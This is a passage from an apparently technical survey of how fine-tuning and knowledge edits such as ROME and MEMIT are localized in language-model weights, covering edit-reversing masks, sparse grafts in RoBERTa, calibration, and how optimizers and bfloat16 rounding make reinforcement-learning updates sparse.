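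All four weights change in this example, and an actual edit also changes weights throughout the matrix. The change is called "rank-one" because it is the product of one column and one row (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*).

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements, such as one that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. In the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, editing made the false answer more likely than the true one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when the prompt was reworded. But the edits work in only one direction. Changing the model's completion of "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in" doesn't change its completion of "The iconic landmark in Seattle is".

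*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which changes thousands of facts at once, whereas ROME changes one fact in one layer. MEMIT calculates one update for all the new keys and values and spreads it roughly equally over several neighbouring layers. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, gave the new answer in 96.7% of cases.

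### One mask for thousands of edits

Holmov and colleagues asked whether such edits depend on the same weights whichever fact is changed. They made 3,000 separate ROME edits, each to a fresh copy of the model, and trained a single mask to undo them all. In each training step, they multiplied the edited matrix for that step's fact by the mask. For MEMIT, they changed 1,000 facts at once and trained the mask on only the last edited layer.

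The restoration term in the loss requires the old answer to be about 20 times as likely as the new one. Another term keeps the masked model's predictions close to those of the original model. The limit on removed weights is 10%, but the final share can exceed it because thresholding comes after training. The table shows the results for edits not used in training. An edit counts as reversed if the model again assigns a higher probability to the old answer than to the new one.

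| Method | Model | Weights removed | Edits reversed | Perplexity: original / edited / masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 10.0% | 82% | 17.8 / 44.5 / 25.7 |
| ROME | LLaMA-3.2 (3 billion) | 10.0% | 79% | 9.5 / 9.6 / 10.1 |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 15.3% | 68% | 7.4 / 8.1 / 7.8 |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 17.8 / 17.9 / 19.0 |
| MEMIT | LLaMA-3.2 | 8.8% | 78% | 9.5 / 10.8 / 12.5 |
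| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 | 7.9% | 70% | 7.4 / 7.7 / 7.7 |

Without the mask, the edited models preferred the old answer in at most 7% of cases. The mask also restored the original model's top prediction for 60–78% of the unseen edits. The top prediction matters most for LLaMA-3.2, where the average probability of the new answer after editing was only about 0.0002. A reversed edit in that model may just mean that one very unlikely word has become more probable than another.

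The unseen edits involved different subjects but the same ten relations as the training edits, so the mask could have relied on something about those relations. Holmov and colleagues then tried it on 1,000 ROME edits from ten other relations. It reversed 77% of them in GPT-2 XL, almost as many as before, and 59% in LLaMA-3.2. So most of the effect does not depend on particular relations, though a fair part of it may in LLaMA-3.2.

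### Suppressed or erased?

Holmov and colleagues conclude that the edits suppress old facts without erasing them. The results on unseen edits support this well. The mask can't contain the old answers to questions it was never trained on, so the information must still be in the edited model. This fits how ROME works, because it changes the response to one key in one layer, and nothing in its formula removes what other layers store about the subject.

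In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) also recovered the original prediction for 80% of held-out edited facts, across three models and five editing methods, by changing only the model's input. When they reran the mask method, it recovered about 73%. Changing the input also improved recall in unedited models, so part of the gain may come from better recall in general.

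It is less clear what the mask has located. The mask sets each selected weight to zero, which removes both the pretrained value and the edit's change, so it could reverse an edit by removing that change or by damaging something else that the new answer needs. In GPT-2 XL, only 18% of the weights it set to zero were among those that ROME had changed most.

For several simple pruning rules, the researchers compared setting the selected weights to zero with restoring their pretrained values. When the rule selected the largest weights of the edited matrix, setting them to zero reversed far more edits. For that rule, at least, losing the pretrained values helped reverse the edits. Restoring the pretrained values at the positions chosen by the learned mask would show whether this is also true of the mask.

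Zeroing the 30% of weights that changed most reversed over 90% of edits without any mask training, so undoing an edit doesn't require finding a special set of weights. A learned mask achieves a similar effect with a third as many weights or fewer.

To test whether edits need the selected weights, Holmov and colleagues kept the mask active while making new edits with ROME. The success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They take this as proof that ROME can't compensate for the blocked weights, but its fixed formula has no step for doing so. The result therefore shows that the standard ROME edit depends on these weights, but not that every possible edit to the layer would. Testing a random mask of the same size would help show how much of the drop is due to general damage.

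The researchers attribute the suppression to what they call overattention. They split up the residual stream to measure how much each component adds to an answer's score. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer contributed about 35 times as much to the new answer as it had to the old one. Attention in later layers then added far more than usual, while later MLPs behaved much as they had before the edit. In LLaMA-3.2, the increase at the edited layer was modest, but attention rose sharply in layers 19 to 21. Applying the mask removed the surge in attention in both models.

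This pattern fits their explanation, but it would also fit an edit that had overwritten the fact. According to Meng and colleagues, in normal recall MLPs retrieve a fact at the subject, and attention in later layers copies it to the end of the sentence. A stronger signal at the subject should therefore raise the contribution of attention whether or not the edit overwrote the fact, and removing that signal should lower it again. Showing that attention does the suppressing would require changing attention directly while leaving the edited matrix alone.

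Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, studied cases where an edited model returns to the old answer. When they switched off certain later attention layers, the old answer no longer overtook the new one. Some heads in these layers were carrying the old knowledge to the end of the sentence. This supports the idea that the old fact survives editing, but it also means that attention can carry either answer and doesn't work only in favour of the edit.

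MLPs may play a larger part in the suppression than Holmov and colleagues suggest. Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, measured how each layer's contributions changed under four editing methods, including ROME and MEMIT. Attention in the middle and later layers was mainly responsible for promoting the new answer, but attention and MLPs together lowered the score of the old one.

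Edited models often fail to apply a new fact to related questions. Holmov and colleagues attribute this to the edit suppressing the old fact, which remains in the model along with everything connected with it. Elhelo and colleagues suggest another explanation, that an edit made in one format may miss the components used to recall the fact in another. Both explanations could be true, and one could test them together by editing a fact in one format and checking whether the shared mask brings back the old answer in all the others.

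## Finding the few fine-tuned weights that carry a new skill

Holmov and colleagues knew which matrix each edit had changed, but ordinary fine-tuning can change tens of millions of weights, most of them only slightly. Panigrahi and colleagues asked whether a newly learned skill depends on all these changes or only a few.

They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on 13 classification tasks. Seven involve single sentences, such as judging whether a film review is favourable (SST-2) or sorting news by topic (AG News). The other six involve pairs, such as deciding whether a passage answers a question (QNLI) or whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP). RoBERTa was pretrained to fill in missing words, so in most of the experiments they phrased each task as a sentence with a gap and trained the model to fill it with a word that stands for the right label. They left the embeddings and the output layer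 at their pretrained values. They mostly used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and the choice of optimizer affects how easy the result is to localize.

### How the search works

The search looks for a mask γ with at most s ones that gives the grafted model the lowest loss L on the task:

minimize L(θ_pre + γ ⊙ (θ_ft − θ_pre)) over γ ∈ {0, 1}^N, subject to Σ γ_i ≤ s.

Both sets of weights stay frozen. Unlike Csordás and colleagues, Panigrahi and colleagues don't draw random masks. They start with a rough guess, γ_base, which selects the weights that fine-tuning moved most, and then learn which entries of the guess to flip. Each weight gets a trainable number S_i, and

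γ = γ_base ⊙ (1 − σ(S)) + (1 − γ_base) ⊙ σ(S).

If σ(S_i) is close to 0, the entry keeps its value from the guess. If it is close to 1, the entry flips, so a selected weight is removed or an unselected one is added. σ(S_i) starts close to 0 for every entry.

Training has no sparsity penalty. The mask stays small because it starts small and trains for only 100 steps. In the main experiments, the starting mask selects 0.001% of the weights, or about 850, and the final mask selects at most 0.01%, or fewer than 8,500.

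The learning rate is 10 million, compared with at most 0.01 for the fine-tuning itself. The derivative suggests why it has to be so large:

∂L/∂S_i = ± (∂L/∂θ_i) × (θ_ft,i − θ_pre,i) × σ(S_i)(1 − σ(S_i)),

with a plus sign for weights outside the starting mask and a minus sign for those inside it. The second factor is usually tiny because fine-tuning moves most weights very little, and the third is close to 0 at the start. The product of the first two factors estimates how much the loss would change if the weight took its fine-tuned value. A weight therefore enters the mask only if fine-tuning moved it and the task is sensitive to that movement.

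### An example with four weights

Suppose again that pretraining left *b* at 0.2 in the two-lamp toy network, and that the skill to learn is lighting P. The signal at P is *a* × *b*. The fine-tuning examples also happen to reward a stronger signal at Q, which was already lit.

| Weight | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Change | Signal at P if only this weight is grafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.22 (dark) |
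| *b* | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 (lit) |
| *c* | 1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 (dark) |
| *d* | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 (dark) |

Fine-tuning changed *d* the most, but only *b* lights P. The starting mask selects only *d*, every σ(S_i) starts at 0.01, and the loss is (1 − signal at P)². The derivative of the loss with respect to S_i is about −0.0063 for *b*, −0.0003 for *a* and zero for the other two. With a learning rate of 1,000, one step raises σ(S_b) from 0.01 to about 0.85, but σ(S_a) only to 0.014. After rounding, the mask selects *b* and *d*, and P lights up.

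The mask still contains *d*, which does nothing for P, because no penalty removes it. In the real experiments, up to about 850 of the selected weights could be similar leftovers. *Localize-and-Stitch* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses the simpler form γ = σ(S) and adds a penalty on the size of the mask. On twelve RoBERTa tasks, with 1% of the weights grafted, the two methods performed almost equally. The newer one averaged 80.4% and the older one 80.1%, compared with 81.1% for the fine-tuned models. The newer method had a clearer advantage on eight image tasks, with 89.5% against 87.1%.

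### How much of the skill the region carries

With 4,096 training examples per class, grafting at most 0.01% of the weights kept at least 95% of the fine-tuned score on every task that Panigrahi and colleagues tested at that size. The average fell from 92.0% to 91.3% on single sentences and from 84.3% to 80.9% on pairs. (Scores are accuracies, except on two paraphrase tasks including QQP, which use F1, a measure that combines precision and recall.)

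The results were weaker with 64 examples per class. On TREC, a dataset of questions to classify by type, the grafted model scored 86.8%, compared with 93.1% for the fine-tuned model. It also scored below 95% of the fine-tuned model's score on two of the six pair tasks.

Reporting the grafted model's score as a percentage of the fine-tuned model's score makes grafting look better than it is, because part of that score doesn't come from fine-tuning. The table includes a control in which the researchers grafted a random 0.01% of the weights. This changes the pretrained model so little that the control's score is probably close to the pretrained model's. The Fisher column gives results for another way of choosing the weights, discussed below.

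| Task | Fine-tuned | Learned region | Highest Fisher information | Random region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.3% | 92.4% | 90.8% | 77.8% |
| AG News | 92.7% | 91.1% | 80.3% | 65.8% |
| QNLI | 88.0% | 84.7% | 65.1% | 50.7% |
| QQP | 79.6% | 76.3% | 57.0% | 51.6% |

With the random control as the baseline, the learned region recovered all of the improvement on SST-2, about 94% on AG News, 91% on QNLI and 88% on QQP, which is still a large share for so few weights.

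In the control, RoBERTa without fine-tuning already classified film reviews and news topics far better than chance, which suggests that it had part of those skills from pretraining. It did no better than chance on QNLI, but a few thousand changed weights can hardly contain everything needed to compare a question with a passage. More likely, pretraining had supplied most of that ability and fine-tuning connected it to the words that stand for the labels. The experiments therefore show that a small set of changes is sufficient for classification tasks that pretraining had largely prepared the model for. Showing that those changes are also necessary would require resetting those weights in the fine-tuned model while keeping all its other changes.

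The grafted model also answers some examples differently from the fine-tuned one. On QNLI, the two agreed on 88.9% of the examples. Because QNLI has only two possible answers, the scores imply that only the fine-tuned model was right on about 7% of the examples and only the grafted model on about 4%.

More training data required a larger region, but not in proportion. With up to 50,000 examples per class, about twelve times as many as before, a region of 0.03% recovered more than 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy on all four datasets tested. On QNLI it scored 88.9%, compared with 91.8% for the fine-tuned model. Making the region four times larger raised this only to 89.6%. The rest of the improvement seems either to be spread over many more weights or to depend on weights the search failed to find.

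The smallest GPT-2 needed 0.05% of its weights, or up to 42,500. Even with that many, its scores on three of twelve tasks were slightly below 95% of the fine-tuned score. On MNLI, a test of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the score fell from 72.3% to 67.6%.

In RoBERTa, most of the selected weights were in the middle layers, although AG News was an exception. They were mainly the attention weights that determine what information a head passes on, the weights in the first matrix of each MLP, and the LayerNorm parameters, which rescale and shift the numbers in the residual stream. He et al. also found LayerNorm strongly represented. This must mean that the selected region includes an unusually large share of the LayerNorm parameters, because RoBERTa-base has only about 37,000 of them, too few to make up most of a 1% region of roughly 850,000 weights.

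### Other ways of choosing the weights

Grafting the weights that moved most during fine-tuning works much less well than using a learned mask when the region is small. He et al. found that this method needs 5–10% of the weights to work best, compared with about 1% for a learned mask.

Choosing weights by sensitivity alone doesn't work well either. Fisher information measures how strongly a model's predictions respond to small changes in a weight. Panigrahi and colleagues computed it in the pretrained model and grafted the weights that scored highest. As the table shows, this nearly matched the learned region on SST-2 but did much worse on the other tasks. This fits the derivative above, which multiplies movement by sensitivity. The two SST-2 regions had an IoU of only about 9%, so their similar performance also suggests that different regions can carry much the same skill.

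BitFit is a fine-tuning method that trains only the biases, the constants that neurons add to their weighted sums. Biases make up about 0.1% of the parameters, but training them alone gave 87.8% on QNLI, almost the same as full fine-tuning. When the researchers instead fine-tuned all the weights and then grafted only the biases, the skill did not transfer well. Biases can learn the skill when they are the only parameters trained, but ordinary fine-tuning stores much of it in other weights.

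Setting the unselected weights to zero, as in lottery-ticket pruning, fails without retraining even when the mask keeps 90% of the weights. With retraining, lottery tickets for fine-tuned language models still usually keep more than 10% of the weights.

Panigrahi and colleagues also retrained the learned region, starting from the pretrained values and keeping all other weights fixed. Accuracy on QNLI rose from 84.7% for the graft to 87.4%, and the score on QQP rose from 76.3% to 78.1%. They conclude that the region forms a meaningful subnetwork of its own. However, like BitFit's success, this shows only that the weights can learn the skill. Adewuyi and colleagues' results with random 1% masks suggest that many other regions might also train well. Retraining a random 0.01% of RoBERTa would show whether the learned region trains unusually well.

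### Calibration

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. Panigrahi and colleagues measure this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort n predictions into M bins by confidence and compute

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) × |conf(B_m) − acc(B_m)|,

where |B_m| is the number of predictions in bin m, conf is their average confidence and acc is the share that are correct. Suppose a model makes 60 predictions with 95% confidence and gets 48 right, and makes 40 with 65% confidence and gets 26 right. The first bin is off by 15 points and the second by none, so the ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 = 9%.

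Grafting reduced this error. With 4,096 examples per class, the average fell from 13.2% to 3.6% on sentence pairs and from 7.5% to 2.5% on single sentences. With 64 examples per class, it fell from 25.3% to 17.5% on sentence pairs and from 11.0% to 7.2% on single sentences. The fine-tuned models often assigned high confidence to wrong answers, while the grafted models' confidence varied much more.

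One possible explanation is that any method that changes few weights would have the same effect. The table shows averages over SST-2, AG News, QNLI and QQP to test this. For LoRA, the percentage refers to the trained parameters it adds.

| Method | Weights trained or grafted | Score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 88.2% | 8.6% |
| Learned graft | 0.01% | 86.1% | 2.2% |
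| Learned graft | 0.1% | 86.9% | 3.1% |
| Learned graft | 1% | 87.2% | 3.6% |
| Learned region, retrained | 0.01% | 87.2% | 2.8% |
| BitFit | 0.1% | 88.2% | 7.2% |
| LoRA | 0.05% | 88.2% | 7.3% |
| Graft by Fisher information | 0.01% | 73.3% | 13.3% |

The number of changed weights clearly matters, since the calibration error of the learned grafts grows with the size of the region. But BitFit and LoRA also train few parameters, and their calibration errors are more than twice those of learned grafts of similar size. The graft chosen by Fisher information is the same size as the smallest learned graft but far worse calibrated. Its low accuracy makes the averages hard to compare, but on SST-2, where it is nearly as accurate as the learned graft, its calibration error is still 8.5% against 3.1%. Panigrahi and colleagues are therefore right that the number of changed weights does not fully explain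 the differences in calibration.

The small grafts may be better calibrated because they fit the training data less closely, rather than because they found the true location of the skill. Full fine-tuning continues until the model gets every training example right, and further training can still lower the loss by making the model more confident. The grafts can't fit the training set perfectly, and their masks train for only 100 steps. One could test this explanation by stopping full fine-tuning earlier, or by shrinking the whole weight update by a constant factor, and then comparing models with the same accuracy.

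### Why a small region may generalize

Panigrahi and colleagues use the same difference in fit to address the older question of why large networks do well on new examples. A network with tens of millions of adjustable weights can fit a few thousand examples perfectly, so classical theory gives no reason to expect it to do well on others. On QNLI, the fine-tuned model scored 100% on the training examples and about 88% on the test set. The theory bounds the gap between training and test performance by the largest gap that any setting of the weights could produce, and for the full network this bound is too large to be useful.

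For a small region, there are far fewer possible settings. If s weights can each take q values, and the search could return Θ different regions for different training sets, then with probability at least 1 − δ the part of the excess error that comes from this gap is at most

2 √((s log q + log Θ + log(1/δ)) / n),

where n is the number of training examples. The full bound adds a term for what the best model loses by changing only the region, and a small term for rounding the weights. A smaller region lowers the first term but may raise the second. For a grafted model that has not been retrained, the researchers also have to assume that it fits the training data almost as well as a retrained one.

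The formula doesn't give a useful guarantee for these experiments. With 5,000 weights stored at 32 bits and the 8,192 training examples for QNLI, the term containing s alone is about 7.4, but the formula assumes the loss is at most 1. Bringing that term below 1 would take more than 440,000 examples. The measurements are more convincing, because when the researchers retrained only the region, the gap between training and test performance was about 1% once there were a few thousand examples.

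They also tracked the skill during fine-tuning. They learned a region from a checkpoint where the model was starting to overfit, then grafted that region's values from other points in training. The grafted model's accuracy rose along with the full model's and levelled off earlier. This suggests that the region captures what the model learns first, and that later changes elsewhere partly fit the remaining training examples.

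### Larger generative models

Results from later studies of models that generate text are less clear, and none of the studies below exactly repeats the RoBERTa experiment on a current model. He et al. grafted 1% of the weights of three fine-tuned versions of the largest GPT-2. Grafting kept all of the fine-tuned accuracy on science questions, but the score on a test of truthfulness fell from 48.8% to 43.6%. On a broad knowledge test, the grafted model scored 26.4% and the fine-tuned model scored 27.3%. Guessing gives 25%, so this last comparison is almost no evidence about localization. The masks were at a disadvantage because the researchers avoided the test questions and trained them on other datasets.

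A random subset of the update can also be enough if it is amplified. *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023) describes a method that randomly discards a share p of the weight update and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p). Some fine-tuned language models performed about as well as before with 90% or even 99% of the update removed. When 99% is removed, each remaining change is multiplied by 100, so the total effect on a neuron with many inputs stays the same on average. Without amplification, a random 1% of the update did almost nothing in RoBERTa, which scored 78.7% on SST-2. Keeping the original fine-tuned values is therefore important to the grafting test, because otherwise a small set of weights can be enough without being in any particular location.

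Lin and colleagues come closest to repeating the RoBERTa experiment on a chat model. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests, then learned a mask over the fixed weight update. The search ended with only 28–34% of the mask switched off, compared with at least 99.99% in RoBERTa. However, their masks select whole rows and columns rather than single weights, and the search stopped when the task loss reached its limit. The model still refused 98–99% of harmful requests at that point, so refusal had not yet begun to fail.

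When they trained the update together with the mask, they could switch off 81%. Joint training concentrates the behaviour in a smaller region, so it doesn't show where ordinary fine-tuning had put that behaviour. Across four models, joint training let them switch off 38–84% of the mask for refusals or a fixed reply of "I don't know", but only 30–55% for writing in the style of Shakespeare, and the model lost much of the style. A change that affects almost every word may need more of the update than a change in when to refuse.

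Reasoning may be even harder to graft. In *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained small models on the long solutions of reasoning models, which contain many phrases such as "wait". They used LoRA and looked for directions in the weight update rather than single weights. Removing a set of shared directions cut these phrases to 0.2–10% of their original frequency, although removing random directions of similar strength often had nearly the same effect. Grafting the shared directions at double strength into a model trained on short answers brought the phrases back early in its solutions, but the model rarely finished a solution. Grafting the whole update had a similar effect, so the problem wasn't just that the selected part was too small.

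*Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) uses a coarser graft, copying all the parameters in a selected span of a reasoning model into a matching instruction-tuned model. It reports that this raised accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems by 3.2 to 5.1 percentage points on average. For newly learned facts, *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) varies the grafted weights by position in the text and finds two routes to a fact, one at the first name mentioned and one at the last token before the answer. A single mask for the whole text can't separate these routes, because it applies the same weights at every position.

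Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training*, learned which pretrained weights to set to zero instead of fine-tuning them. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, deleting fewer than 0.05% of the weights raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 60.3% to 83.6%. Full fine-tuning reached 83.2%, and training a random 0.05% of the weights reached 83.1%. In a 1-billion-parameter model, deletion was less effective, reaching 54.4% compared with 60.5% for full fine-tuning.

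The lottery-ticket comparison in RoBERTa failed because it deleted too much of what the model had learned in pretraining. Here, a few deletions leave nearly all of that in place but change how the model uses it. If deleting some weights and training a random set of others can both produce the same improvement, the small size of a grafting region is stronger evidence that pretraining prepared the model well than that the skill has a unique location. Some of the ability may still be new, since the models with deleted weights solved problems that the original models had failed in all 128 attempts. However, a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts would also usually fail 128 times in a row.

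## Why some fine-tuning updates are easy to localize and others are not

Panigrahi and colleagues found their small grafting regions in RoBERTa models fine-tuned with SGD. They repeated the experiment with AdamW, the standard optimizer for large language models, on film reviews (SST-2) and matching questions with passages (QNLI). With the embeddings frozen, the two optimizers produce similarly accurate models, but the researchers found no sparse graft that performed well in the AdamW models. Whether a small sufficient set of weights exists therefore depends on both the task and how training distributed the changes.

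### How an optimizer spreads an update

Let g be the gradient of the loss for one weight and η the learning rate. SGD and AdamW change the weight as follows:

SGD: θ ← θ − ηg

AdamW: θ ← θ − η m / (√v + ε)

Here m and v are running averages of the gradient and of its square, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. AdamW also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If the gradient g stays constant, m equals g and √v equals |g|, so the weight moves by about η however small the gradient is. Under SGD, a weight whose gradient is a thousand times smaller moves a thousand times less.

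Suppose a model has 100 weights, one with a gradient of 10 and the rest with gradients of 0.1. For a small step, each weight lowers the loss by roughly its gradient times the distance it moves. SGD moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, so the contributions are proportional to 10² = 100 for the strong weight and 0.1² = 0.01 for each weak one. Grafting the strong weight alone then keeps 99% of the improvement. AdamW moves all the weights equally far, so the contributions are proportional to 10 and 0.1. The strong weight then provides only half of the improvement, and keeping 95% of it takes 91 of the 100 weights. Real gradients vary from step to step, which makes the contrast less extreme.

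Panigrahi and colleagues recovered sparse grafts with AdamW by adding an ℓ1 penalty to the fine-tuning loss:

0.001 × Σ |θ_i − θ_pre,i|.

The penalty pulls each weight towards its pretrained value with a constant strength of 0.001, so a weight moves away only if the task gradient is stronger. AdamW rescales the combined gradient but doesn't change its sign, so a weight that matters little to the task still returns to its pretrained value. In the example, a penalty of 0.2 would hold back the 99 weak weights and hardly affect the strong one.

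Fine-tuning with the penalty produces a different model, so we can't use it to tell where the skill is in the original AdamW model. That model might still contain a small region that the search missed. The search runs for only 100 steps and begins with the weights that moved most, which is a poor starting point if most weights moved about equally far.

AdamW also produced localized regions without a penalty when the researchers fine-tuned one model on several tasks at once. They speculate that having to do well on all the tasks encourages the model to localize its skills. But their multi-task search began with an empty mask instead of a mask of the weights that had moved most, which may explain part of the difference.

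### Reinforcement learning changes fewer weights

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after this stage, counting a weight as changed if it differed by more than 0.00001. Only 4% to 31.5% of the weights had changed, even though developers normally use AdamW for this stage too and one might expect it to change nearly every weight. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, changed 85–94%.

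The changes were spread about evenly over the layers and weight matrices. But the LayerNorm parameters hardly changed, even though they had been strongly represented in RoBERTa's grafting regions.

Two fine-tuning runs that differed only in their random seed each changed 36.7% of the weights. About 60% of the weights changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance (an intersection over union of 0.43, compared with 0.22). The overlap was still above chance when the researchers changed the seed, data and algorithm together.

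They then restarted training from the original model and updated only the weights that full training had changed. They did this with DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and with PRIME, which rewards the model's own solutions. The restricted runs scored slightly higher on average than full training, with 41.9% against 40.3% for DPO and 72.2% against 69.8% for PRIME.

The researchers also report that the restricted and full models were nearly identical, with 94.0% of the weights matching for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME. Much of this agreement is automatic, because most weights did not change in the full run and were frozen in the restricted one. All the weights matched within a tolerance of 0.0001, but a tolerance that large may also hide much of what reinforcement learning changed.

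Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that updates are sparse when the training text resembles what the model would already write. Reinforcement learning itself doesn't seem to be the main cause. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers that the model had written itself changed only about 9% of the weights, while DPO changed more than 90% when the model had not first trained on similar data. Removing the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point made almost no difference to how sparse the updates were.

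### How much of the sparsity is rounding

Most of these models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. An update smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's size is usually lost to rounding. For a weight of 0.02, that threshold is about 0.00008. At a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning, one AdamW step is about 0.000003, so changing the stored value would take about 26 steps in the same direction.

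Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured this in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient, but about 99% of the bfloat16 values stayed the same. Training software usually keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights in which small updates can add up, so the share of changed weights grows over time. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports this growth in models with 1 and 4 billion parameters. In the PRIME run, growth slowed once about 20% of the weights had changed.

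A more direct test is to train without the coarse rounding. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) did this in *RL's Razor* by repeating their training in 32-bit precision. Performance was identical but the updates were no longer sparse, so the small share of changed weights in their bfloat16 models was due to the number format.

The fixed tolerance of 0.00001 is also unreliable, because the gap between neighbouring bfloat16 values depends on the size of the weight. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a tolerance that scales with the weight and found that reinforcement learning had changed 8–64% of the weights in a newer set of models. Supervised fine-tuning had changed 81–99%, so the two kinds of training still differ. Raising the learning rate in reinforcement learning removed most of the sparsity, as the rounding explanation predicts.

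Zhu and colleagues nevertheless argue that rounding is only part of the explanation. They compared five models that different groups had trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, with different data and algorithms. In one layer, the sets of changed weights overlapped with an IoU of 0.55 to 0.60, depending on the matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. The changes formed stripes along rows or columns. They conclude that the pretrained model steers updates towards certain regions and that rounding hides the smaller updates elsewhere.

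Rounding could also produce some of this agreement. Small weights need smaller updates to change visibly, and all five runs started from the same model, so the weights near zero should change visibly in every run even if training updated all weights by the same amount. In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues rotated the weights without changing the model's function, and the excess overlap disappeared. But the rotation also changes which weights are close to zero, so this result is consistent with both. Comparing the changed sets with random sets of weights of similar magnitude would help distinguish the two explanations.

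### Weights that changed and weights that matter

The optimizer affects localization in reinforcement learning, as it did in RoBERTa. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics with four optimizers. RMSProp adapts the step size for each weight but has no momentum (the running average m). SGD with momentum has m but does not adapt the step size for each weight. The scores are averages over six tests with the longer answer limit.

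| Optimizer | Adaptive step size | Weights changed, 8-billion model | Score | Weights changed, 1.7-billion model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | Yes | 8.7% | 69.5 | 8.9% | 58.2 |
| RMSProp | Yes | 13.5% | 71.1 | 13.6% | 59.0 |
| SGD with momentum | No | 0.01% | 67.3 | 0.06% | 57.7 |
| SGD | No | 0.01% | 70.0 | 0.06% | 56.8 |

The optimizers with adaptive step sizes changed over a hundred times as many weights as the others, so momentum isn't responsible for the difference. The researchers suggest that adaptive step sizes enlarge tiny updates that rounding would otherwise remove. The scores are similar, so most of the changes AdamW makes seem unnecessary for these tasks.

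If training leaves 99.99% of a model's stored weights unchanged, the other 0.01% must account for the whole improvement, because grafting them onto the original model gives the trained model. No mask search is needed to show that they are sufficient. This is slightly inexact because the fixed tolerance ignores small changes to weights near zero. How impressive the result is depends on how much the models improved, which can't be determined by comparing final scores between optimizers.

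Fine-tuning may also change many weights in ways that don't help the task, as it changed *d* when it strengthened the signal to lamp P in the toy network. In *RL's Razor*, the 32-bit runs changed far more weights than the bfloat16 runs but performed no better, so most of the extra changes probably didn't improve the score.

Mukherjee and colleagues' restricted runs, like the retraining of the region in RoBERTa, show only that the selected weights can learn the task. The runs lack a comparison with random sets of the same size. Adewuyi and colleagues found that random sets performed about as well as full training even when only 0.05% of the weights were trainable, but much worse at 0.01%. Smaller sets needed higher learning rates, 100 times the usual rate for 1% of the weights and 1,000 times for 0.05%, presumably because each weight had to move further to make up for the frozen ones.

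Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026) later found, in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, that the choice of weights does matter. Before training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, they computed the Fisher information of every weight, which measures how sensitive the model's output is to that weight. They then trained only the most sensitive weights. Training 0.1% of the weights gave 85% of the improvement from full training, and training 5% gave 99%. Random sets of the same size did substantially worse throughout.

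The two studies used different models and training settings, and learning rates may explain part of the disagreement. A random set contains mostly insensitive weights, which must change more to have the same effect as sensitive ones. The comparison therefore depends on whether the researchers found a suitable learning rate for each set.

Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng also offer a reason why gradients concentrate on a few weights. The expected gradient g_i for weight i satisfies

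|g_i| ≤ A √F_i,

where F_i is the weight's Fisher information and A measures the strength of the training signal. In reinforcement learning, A depends on how much the rewards for different answers to the same question vary. An insensitive weight can't have a large expected gradient unless A is large. Before training, the 1% of weights with the highest Fisher information included 47% of the 1% with the largest gradients, compared with 1% expected by chance.

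At each position in the text, a weight's Fisher information is the variance in how strongly a small change to that weight affects the scores of the possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose "tea" and "coffee" each have a probability of one half. If increasing a weight by one unit raises both scores by 2, the probabilities stay the same and the variance is 0. If it raises only the score for "tea" by 2, the variance is 1. When a model trains on its own text, the scores of the likely next tokens tend to respond similarly to changes in many of the weights, so those weights have low Fisher information.

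This fits the finding that training on familiar text leads to sparse updates. But the bound limits gradients, not optimizer steps. AdamW can turn a small, steady gradient into a full-sized step, so low-sensitivity weights may still change.

Choosing weights by Fisher information worked poorly for most grafts in RoBERTa, but those grafts kept the values the selected weights had reached when all the weights were trained together. Here, only the selected weights are trained while the rest stay frozen, so training can adjust them to work without the other changes.

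### Training the mask and the update together

Lin and colleagues also let the selected weights adapt to the removal of the others. Masking a finished update can only keep or discard each part of it, so if fine-tuning spread a change across many weights, the mask has to keep them all.

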